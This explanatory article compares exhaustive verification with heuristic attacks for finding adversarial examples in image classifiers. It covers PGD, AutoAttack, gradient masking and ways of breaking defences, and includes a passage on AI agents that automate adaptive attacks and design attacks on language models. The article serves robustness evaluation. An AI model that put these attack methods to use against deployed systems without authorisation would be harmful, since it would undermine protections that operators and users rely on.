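# Exhaustive and heuristic search for adversarial examples: what each guarantees about a deep network

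## Adversarial examples and what a search for them can show

An adversarial example is an input that a neural network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. Illustrations are usually images, such as the two pictures of a panda in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which look identical to the eye although the network labels only the original correctly. Evaluators search for such inputs in two ways. A heuristic search, or attack, tries some of the possible changes to an input, chosen by gradients, random sampling or rules of thumb. An exhaustive search accounts for every change within a stated limit, either by checking changes one by one or by proving something about whole groups of them at once. Exhaustive search takes far more computation, but if it finds no adversarial example, evaluators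 can conclude that none exists within that limit.

### Scores, margins and small changes

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. An image is input as a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class from these numbers, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many networks add a last step, softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. This preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

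The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2 for "truck", the margin is 0.5. If a small change to the pixels lowers "cat" to 3.9 and raises "dog" to 4.2, the margin becomes −0.3 and the network misclassifies the picture. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which a cautious evaluator also counts as a failure because the label depends on how the software breaks ties.

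Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and were surprised by how small a change was enough to cause a misclassification. On every network they studied, from small ones for handwritten digits to large ones for photographs, they could alter each sample so that the network misclassified it and a person could hardly see the difference. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

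In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for many small input changes to add up to a large change in output. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude a, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·a·n. The effect grows with n even though each input changes by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changing each by 1/255 can move the score by about 590 times the average weight magnitude.

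### Two small networks

A network with a single input is enough to show what a search can and cannot establish. Let the input x run from 0 to 1, let the starting input be 0.3, and let the margin be

m(x) = 1 − k·ReLU(x − 0.6) + 2k·ReLU(x − 0.7) − k·ReLU(x − 0.8),

where ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z, a function that many networks apply at every hidden unit. It makes a network linear in pieces. Up to 0.6 all three ReLU terms are zero and the margin is 1. Past 0.6 the margin falls with slope k. At 0.7 the middle term, which has twice the weight, turns the slope upwards, and at 0.8 the last term cancels what remains, so that the margin is back at 1 and stays there. The result is flat except for one V-shaped dip, whose lowest value is 1 − k/10.

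| x | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of network A (k = 20) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Margin of network B (k = 8) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Network A fails on every input from 0.65 to 0.75, including the ties at both ends. Network B classifies every input correctly, and its smallest margin is 0.2, at input 0.7.

### One point against all points

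The perturbation region is the set of changed versions of one input over which the label ought to stay the same. About any such region an evaluator can make one of two claims:

- some point in the region has a margin of zero or less;
- every point in the region has a positive margin.

Exactly one of them is true, and they require very different evidence. A single point, called a counterexample, is enough to prove that a failure exists. Anyone who evaluates network A at 0.7 and gets −1 has proved it, whether they found the point by calculation or luck. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which research groups run rival programs on the same questions, relies on this. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When programs disagree, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks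 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, therefore put the burden of proof on the program that reports a failure, which must supply a valid input.

Testing a finite list of points cannot prove that the margin is positive everywhere in a continuous region. Suppose an evaluator tries 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Both networks give a margin of 1 at every point, so the evaluator cannot tell A from B. Adding more points does not solve this, because any finite list leaves gaps between neighbouring points, and three ReLU terms can put a dip like network A's inside a gap without changing the margin at any tried point. The same results are therefore consistent with a network that has many counterexamples as well as one that has none.

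Evaluating a network at a few points can prove a lower bound on its margin over a whole range only if we also know how the margin behaves between those points. Network B's margin is a straight line between each neighbouring pair of 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, and the lowest margin at these five points is 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere from 0 to 1.

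Researchers use different names for searching for violations and for trying to rule them out. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call the first "auditing" and the second "verification", and note that an audit that finds nothing does not prove robustness. Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, calls the first "falsification" and summarizes it as "good for attacks, no guarantees".

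### Writing down the question

Both kinds of search need a definition of "slightly changed" before they can start. In VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification, each problem consists of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. The two conditions together describe a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. An input meets both if it lies in the allowed region and the network scores an incorrect class highest. A program that proves no input meets both conditions has proved the network robust on that region.

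Most regions contain all inputs within a certain distance, the radius ε, of the starting input. The norm is the way of measuring that distance. Carlini and Wagner describe the three common norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L0 is the number of coordinates (for images, pixels) that change. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2 and 784 in L0. An L∞ radius of 0.1 therefore includes the faint overall shift but not the single-pixel change, while an L0 radius of 1 includes the single-pixel change but not the overall shift.

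The size of such a region varies greatly. For VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, the competition's questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Other questions don't involve images. One set is about networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, where between 2 and 16 of the inputs may vary by 5 to 40 percent.

The radius needs a unit as well as a number, and the unit is easy to mistake. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a radius of 1/255, which is one step of an ordinary 8-bit image on the 0-to-1 scale. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, evidently in steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues uses a radius of 0.007, which is the smallest 8-bit step after conversion to the numbers that the network GoogLeNet works with.

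A stored image can take only 256 values per colour channel, so an evaluator can test robustness on the grid of such images or on the whole continuum around them. A proof for the continuum also covers the grid, which lies inside it, but a proof for the grid does not cover the continuum. For example, if a sensor could deliver only the inputs 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to network A, then A would be robust on that grid, with a margin of 1 at all six points, even though it misclassifies a tenth of the continuum. Similarly, a counterexample with fractional pixel values may be classified correctly once those values are rounded to save it as an image file. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distances between integer images from the start. Testing on the grid seems right if the network only ever receives 8-bit files, but probably not if other software rescales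 or blends the images first.

Distance in pixel values is a poor description of some changes that matter in practice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters many pixels a great deal but makes no difference to a person. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the region by the parameters of the change, such as an interval of angles, scaling factors, shears or shifts. If only the angle varies, the region is a curve through the space of images, and network A's single input could be an angle. One parameter is easier to search than 150,528, but trying finitely many angles does not cover an interval. The curve is also hard to analyze because interpolation between pixels makes each pixel value a jagged function of the angle. Verifiers therefore tend to enclose the curve in a simpler, larger shape. A proof for the larger shape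 also holds for the rotations inside it, but a counterexample may be an image that no rotation produces.

#### Fixed radius or smallest distance

Once the region is fixed, the evaluator can ask whether the lowest margin in it is positive. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and Batten and his co-authors both write this as a minimisation. For each wrong class, the evaluator finds the smallest value, over the region, of the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. With ten classes there are nine minimisations, and the smallest of the nine results is the lowest margin.

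A search can instead look for the nearest misclassified input. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that produces a given wrong label, and approximated the answer because the exact problem is hard. For network A, the nearest counterexample to 0.3 is 0.65, at a distance of 0.35, so A is robust at any radius below 0.35 but not at 0.35 or above. An attack that finds 0.7 shows only that the distance to the nearest counterexample is at most 0.4, while a proof of robustness at radius 0.3 shows that it is more than 0.3. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks in general as giving upper bounds on robustness and proofs as giving lower bounds. They add that an attack that often fails gives an upper bound of little use.

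#### One input at a time

Whether network A is robust therefore depends on the starting input and the radius. Around 0.3 it is robust at radius 0.3 but not at radius 0.4, and around 0.6 it is not robust even at radius 0.05. A guarantee covers one starting input and one region, and it does not extend to other inputs in the test set or to other kinds of change. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this property local robustness and notes that a global version appears significantly harder to check. A global version also has to be stated carefully, because any network that uses more than one label on a continuous range of inputs has a boundary, and inputs next to that boundary change label under tiny changes. From here on, the region for networks A and B is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is radius 0.7 around 0.3.

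Definitions also differ over which label must stay the same across the region. Many use the label the network gives the starting input, so a network that calls a cat a dog throughout the region counts as robust. If the definition uses the margin of the correct class instead, the unchanged picture is already a counterexample, at distance zero. An accuracy figure depends on the correct label, so an evaluator who uses the first definition has to remove misclassified starting inputs before counting.

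### What people would call the changed image

All of this assumes that the label should stay the same across the region. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that it says will find adversarial examples in a user-specified region if they exist. The paper explicitly assumes that a human observer would put every point in that region in the same class. No search over the network can test this assumption, because it depends on human judgment.

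The assumption that a small perturbation leaves an image's correct label unchanged can fail badly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to alter handwritten digits, within the usual perturbation limits, so that people would read them as different digits. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, human labellers changed their answer for 88% of the images altered by hand and 37% of those altered by an automated procedure. The researchers then tested a network that had been proven to keep the correct test label throughout that radius on 87% of test images. Its labels matched the human ones on only 12% of the handmade images. The proof was still sound, because it guaranteed that the network's label would stay constant within the radius, even for images that had become different digits.

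A radius of 0.4 is extreme. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust around two images of different classes. But the problem also occurs at smaller radii. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small, and the images came from attacks on one unusually robust network, so the estimate is weak evidence about ordinary points of the region. It does suggest that 100% is the wrong target at this radius, since people would score about 90%.

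A better norm would help, but Tramèr and his co-authors prove that a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Evaluators therefore have to choose a radius small enough that the images within it plausibly keep their label, and look at some of the images near its edge.

### Verdicts, and two meanings of "complete"

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a region contains no counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as a function with three possible values: 1 if it proves robustness, −1 if it finds a counterexample and 0 if the result is unknown. Unknown results are normal because many verifiers compute only a lower bound on the lowest margin, not the lowest margin itself. For network B, whose lowest margin is 0.2, a lower bound of 0.1 proves robustness. A lower bound of −0.4 is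 also correct, but it doesn't settle whether the network is robust.

A method is sound if every "robust" verdict it gives is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a correct "robust" verdict or a real counterexample. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma and Samavi, 2026) uses "complete" in this sense, for methods that return a definite yes or no given sufficient time. Strictly, this definition of completeness includes soundness, so the common phrase "sound and complete" is a little redundant.

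Other authors use "complete" differently, which can mislead readers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every input on which robustness holds. This definition places no requirement on inputs where robustness fails, so even a program that always reports "robust" is complete. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is also complete, because it cannot find one where none exists. The paper itself concludes that a plain attack on the network as deployed is complete but not sound.

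| Method | Sound | Complete: always a definite, correct answer | Complete as Szász and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that reports "robust" when it finds nothing | no | no | yes |
| Attack that reports "unknown" when it finds nothing | yes | no | no |
| One lower bound over the whole region, "unknown" if it is not positive | yes | no | no |
| Exhaustive search that runs to its end | yes | yes | yes |

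The attack that reports "unknown" is sound only because it never gives a "robust" verdict at all, so soundness alone is no recommendation either.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines "complete" much as Szász and his co-authors do, and *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) uses "just complete verification" for the search for adversarial examples. But *E-Globe* (2026) lists gradient attacks among the incomplete verifiers. The same attack can therefore be called complete in one paper and incomplete in another, even when the papers agree on what it does. A reader who sees "complete" in a tool's description should check what the tool reports when it finds no adversarial example.

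Definitions also differ on ties. Szász and his co-authors require a margin of at least zero, so a tie counts as safe, while Batten and colleagues require a strictly positive margin. The margin of a third network with k = 10 would touch zero at x = 0.7 and never go below it, so the network would be robust by the first definition and have a counterexample by the second. The strict definition is safer on a real computer, where rounding error can make an exact zero slightly positive or negative.

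## Heuristic search with gradient attacks

A gradient attack starts at some point in the perturbation region and repeatedly moves in a direction that should lower the margin. It gets this direction from the gradient, which gives, for each input number, the rate at which an output of the network changes as that number increases slightly. Finding these rates one at a time for a colour photograph would take about 150,000 evaluations of the network. Deep-learning software computes all of them in one forward and one backward pass, which makes gradient attacks fast enough to use on very large networks.

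### From one step to many

An attacker first chooses a loss, a number that should be high where the network fails. One choice is the negative of the margin. A more common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Most training programs already compute it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced in 2014 together with their linearity argument, takes a single step:

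x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss L at x, and "sign" replaces each of its entries by +1, 0 or −1. Every input number with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full radius ε. If the loss were linear across the region, no other point within L∞ radius ε would have a higher loss. But the loss of a real network is not linear, and the gradient at the starting image describes it only near that image.

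Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the update for any norm. For L∞ it is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ))),

where α is the step size and Proj moves a point that has left the region back to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, this just means clipping each number. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the radius is 8 and the step size is 2. Four upward steps take the pixel to 108, and a fifth step to 110 gets clipped back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves down again. FGSM would have sent it straight to 92 or 108 and left it there.

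### PGD on networks A and B

PGD finds no counterexample on network A when it starts from 0.3. The margin is flat from 0 to 0.6, so the gradient at 0.3 is zero, and so is its sign. After a thousand steps, the attack is still at 0.3, where the margin is 1. A larger step size doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. PGD behaves the same way on network B, so it finds no counterexample for either network, even though A misclassifies a tenth of the interval.

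The usual remedy is to restart from random points. A starting point drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 lands in A's dip, between 0.6 and 0.8, with probability 0.2. Inside the dip, the slope leads towards the bottom, and one step of 0.05 reaches a failing input. Ten independent restarts all miss the dip with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The gradient helps here because the dip is twice as wide as the failing stretch, which runs from 0.65 to 0.75. Without gradient steps, a random point must land in the failing stretch itself, and ten such points all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

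On network B, restarts that land in the dip move close to 0.7, where the margin is lowest but still positive. The attack again finds no counterexample, this time because the network is robust. An evaluator who sees only "no counterexample found" can't distinguish this result from the one run in nine on A in which all ten restarts miss the counterexample.

The step size and the number of steps also matter. At 0.62, network A's margin is 0.6. From there, an attack with steps of 0.001 reaches 0.63 after ten steps and the first failing input, at 0.65, after thirty. A step of 0.3 jumps over the dip to 0.92, where the margin is flat and the attack gets stuck. With steps that long, a restart on A succeeds only if it starts on a failing input.

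In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a similar problem on real networks. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations was a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The evaluator chooses only the total number of steps.

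### Restarts in many dimensions

A success chance of 0.2 per restart can become tiny when a network has many inputs. Suppose the margin is flat except for a dip where every one of d inputs lies between 0.6 and 0.8. A random start then lands in the dip with probability 0.2ᵈ, which is about one in ten million for ten inputs and about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ for the 784 inputs of a small greyscale digit. If the dip depended on only one of the 784 inputs, the chance would still be 0.2. Most real networks also aren't flat over most of the region, so the gradient usually gives the search a direction to follow, but the search may end at a local minimum where the margin is still positive.

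Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, measured how far restarts can fall short. One network they tested classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had been trained against L∞ attacks. At an L2 radius of 2, PGD with a single start left 81.2% of 500 test images correctly classified. With 10,000 random restarts, the figure dropped to 53.6%. Their own attack reduced it to 3.2%.

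That attack relies on a ReLU network being piecewise linear. Within one piece, finding the nearest counterexample is a convex problem, which standard optimization methods can solve. The attack starts from five misclassified points, which it finds on the lines between the image and training images of other classes. From each point, it solves the problem in up to 500 pieces, always searching near the best counterexample so far. Solving it in every piece would find the nearest counterexample overall, but there are far too many pieces.

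This was an unusually bad case for PGD, perhaps because the network had been trained against one norm and attacked in another. On a digit network trained against L2 attacks, PGD with 10,000 restarts did slightly better than the new attack at the larger radii. An evaluator can't know beforehand whether PGD will do badly on a given network, which is a good reason to run attacks that work on different principles.

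### Choosing the loss

An attack can fail because of a poor loss, even when its steps are well chosen. Cross-entropy, for example, can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a counterexample. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 at one point and each of the others about 0.09. The label is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.6. At another point, the network gives the correct class 0.4 and a single wrong class 0.6, so it misclassifies the point, but the cross-entropy is only 0.9. An attack that maximized cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first point and report no counterexample. The reversed margin avoids this problem because it is positive exactly where a wrong class scores highest.

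Cross-entropy can also fail because of rounding. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change any of its labels, so the network is as robust as before. But the cat picture from the earlier example now has scores of 4,100 for "cat", 3,600 for "dog" and −2,000 for "truck". The softmax probability of "dog" becomes about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a real network with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD achieved very little until they divided the scores by a constant.

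They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and reverses the sign. For the cat picture, the loss is −0.5/6.1, or about −0.08, both before and after the multiplication. A targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class at a time.

In their comparison on 43 networks, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Switching to the DLR loss lowered this to 50.5%, and adding the automatic step size lowered it to 48.5%, so changing the loss helped more on average than changing the step size. But these averages obscure the most important cases, because a loss that works on most networks can fail almost completely on one.

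### Combining attacks

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It tries random changes, keeps those that bring the scores closer to a misclassification, and stops after 5,000 evaluations.

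AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. A network's empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and on which the attacks fail. Its true robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that have no counterexample in their region. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because the attacks may have missed some counterexamples.

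The following results are for four CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of about 8/255. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Claimed by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
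| Very large scores | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| A defence with no robustness left | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss would have credited the last network with 89.5% robust accuracy, although nearly every test image has an adversarial example. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best on the k-Winners-Take-All network, where FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks in the study.

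Croce and Hein tested 49 networks that use no randomness, taken from recent papers on defences. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts. AutoAttack is still the usual test for defences. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), which presents an attack on defences that add a dummy class to the network's outputs, describes it as the de facto gold standard.

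### Defences that hide the gradient

Many failures of gradient attacks come from defences, which are changes to a network or its inputs meant to make it more robust. Some defences leave the counterexamples in place and only make the gradient useless for finding them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Network A around 0.3 is a simple case.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

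Some of these defences contained a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel either has no effect or flips a digit, so there is no slope to follow. Athalye and his co-authors ran the true network forwards but substituted a smooth approximation for this step when computing the gradient. The approximation only affects which input the attack tries next. The true network still produces the label, so any counterexample the attack finds is real. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a radius of 0.031, compared with 50% under the developers' own attack.

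Other defences use randomness. One of the nine randomly resized and padded each image, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws overcame this and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. A third group of defences runs the image through a very long computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. One of these, PixelDefend, first moves each image towards more typical ones. Its claimed accuracy of 46% fell to 9%.

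Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, runs an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the resulting images correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level of about 47% at radius 0.031. The developers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, but the new attack lowered this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The network had not learned to resist strong attacks because the developers had trained it against a weak one.

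### Attacks built for one defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after a defence is final, with full knowledge of how the defence works. By 2020 almost every paper on a new defence included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless chose thirteen recently published defences and broke them all without needing new techniques. In many of the original evaluations, the developers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

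A standard attack suite is a good minimum test, but it can overstate robustness considerably compared with an attack tailored to the defence. The k-Winners-Take-All defence is an example. Each layer of such a network passes on only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which values are kept, and the loss jumps from one plateau to another. The gradient is accurate on each plateau but doesn't indicate where the next jump leads. Tramèr and his co-authors smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. On a network with a claimed accuracy of 50%, a hundred steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left 18.5% on a network with the same kind of defence (see the table above).

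Some defences were much easier to break. One passed the scores through log(exp(y)), which mathematically returns y but makes the gradients numerically unstable, and it failed as soon as the attackers removed that step. Another used so much internal randomness that it misclassified 5 to 10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

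A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Standard adaptive attacks cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

The same difficulty arises unintentionally in spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Pulses have no useful derivative, so both training and attacks rely on a substitute derivative. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the same substitute used in training can give a false sense of security, and tries several substitutes in turn.

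Some recent defences have not been broken. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, seemed robust because its gradients were masked, and adaptive attacks defeated it. Another, whose reconstructions look more realistic, lost only a little accuracy. Against this second defence, PGD with the true gradient was the best attack or close to it, as expected if the gradient is not masked. At a radius of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, which suggests some masking. Given the record of earlier defences, surviving the attacks in one paper is fairly weak evidence of robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training still holds up in tests but scales poorly to larger models and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

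#### Attacks written by AI agents

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and his co-authors had concluded "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 51 defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. For each defence, an agent had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed radius, and it broke the defence if accuracy fell below half its original level. In the final results, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences.

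The first version of the benchmark also recorded where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a useful FGSM step on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Much of the difficulty therefore came from old and untidy code. But where masked gradients were the obstacle at the last step, the agent never found the right fix. The models in the benchmark date from 2024 and 2025, and later agents have gone further in a related field. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. An evaluator who wants to rule out an easy adaptive attack can now ask an agent to look for one, although the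 agent's failure to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

### What attacks do well

The best argument for attacks is that a counterexample is conclusive, however the attack found it. Anyone can verify it by checking that it lies within the region and running it through the network again. Checking the region is essential. Zhang and colleagues published incorrect results in an earlier version of their report because a bug had made their changes to the inputs ten times larger than the allowed radius.

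Attacks also run on the deployed network, including its preprocessing and rounding, whereas a proof may concern an idealized version with exact arithmetic. An attack's running time depends on how long each evaluation takes and how many the evaluator allows. AutoAttack uses at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further evaluations per image, regardless of the region's size.

Strong attack suites can also come close to the true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network at L∞ radius 0.3, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 93.96%, and the network's developers had proved a lower bound of 93.32%, so the attack's estimate was at most 0.64 percentage points too high. The gap may be larger for other networks, because this one was trained to make such proofs possible. For networks without proofs, a result that later attacks barely lower is somewhat reassuring. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that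 kept about 47% accuracy in 2018 still kept 44% under AutoAttack two years later. But agreement between attacks can mislead. On the MNIST network that fell to 3.2%, PGD with 10,000 restarts and a long run of Carlini and Wagner's attack had both left more than half of the images correctly classified.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

When an attack finds little, either the network is robust or the attack is poor. Athalye and his co-authors list five warning signs of a poor attack:

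- a larger radius doesn't lead to more successes;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds counterexamples where the gradient attack finds none;
- an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it;
- a single step does better than many steps.

The first sign follows from the definition of the region. A larger radius includes every point of a smaller one, so the number of images with a counterexample can only stay the same or grow. If the measured success rate doesn't rise after a large increase in radius, the search has probably failed. With no limit, the region contains every possible image, including clear examples of other classes, so accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marks on ballots, applies this test. At a radius of 255/255, one version of PGD still left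 16% accuracy on one network. The researchers took this as evidence of gradient masking and then refined their attack.

Network A shows why it is useful to run several of these checks. PGD started at 0.3 finds no counterexample at radius 0.3 or 0.7, which is suspicious. On network B the same result is correct, because B has no counterexample anywhere in its range. Random sampling distinguishes the two networks, since about 10,000 of 100,000 random points fail on A and none fail on B. In 784 dimensions, random sampling could easily miss a dip like A's, so finding nothing would be much less informative.

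Another useful test is to keep doubling the number of steps and restarts until the accuracy under attack stops falling. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, so its attacks may have stopped too early. Levelling off is necessary but not sufficient to show that an attack is strong enough, since PGD from 0.3 on network A levels off at once, so it helps to change the kind of attack as well as its length. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a particularly easy variation to try. It can't change the network's robustness, so if the accuracy is lower afterwards, the earlier attack was at fault.

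An attack can pass all of these tests and still be weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studies defences that inject random noise into the network. It finds that the five signs do not catch every case of masked gradients, even though researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. The checks also do not rule out a counterexample that someone has planted where strong attacks will miss it.

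## What random sampling can guarantee

Neither a failed attack nor random sampling can rule out a counterexample, but sampling can bound the fraction of the region that counterexamples fill. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) distinguishes verifying whether the region contains any counterexample from estimating the probability that a randomly drawn point is one.

That probability depends on how the evaluator draws the points, even though the network's counterexamples stay the same. If every input from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a random point has a 10% chance of being a counterexample for network A. If the inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance is about 0.02%.

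### A bound from clean samples

Suppose the network misclassifies a share p of the region, measured under the chosen distribution. It then classifies one random point correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent points all correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1% or more, it would classify 300 points all correctly with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. An evaluator who tests 300 random points and finds no errors can therefore state with 95% confidence that the network misclassifies less than 1% of the region. For other sample sizes, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For a million points with no errors, the 95% limit is about three in a million.

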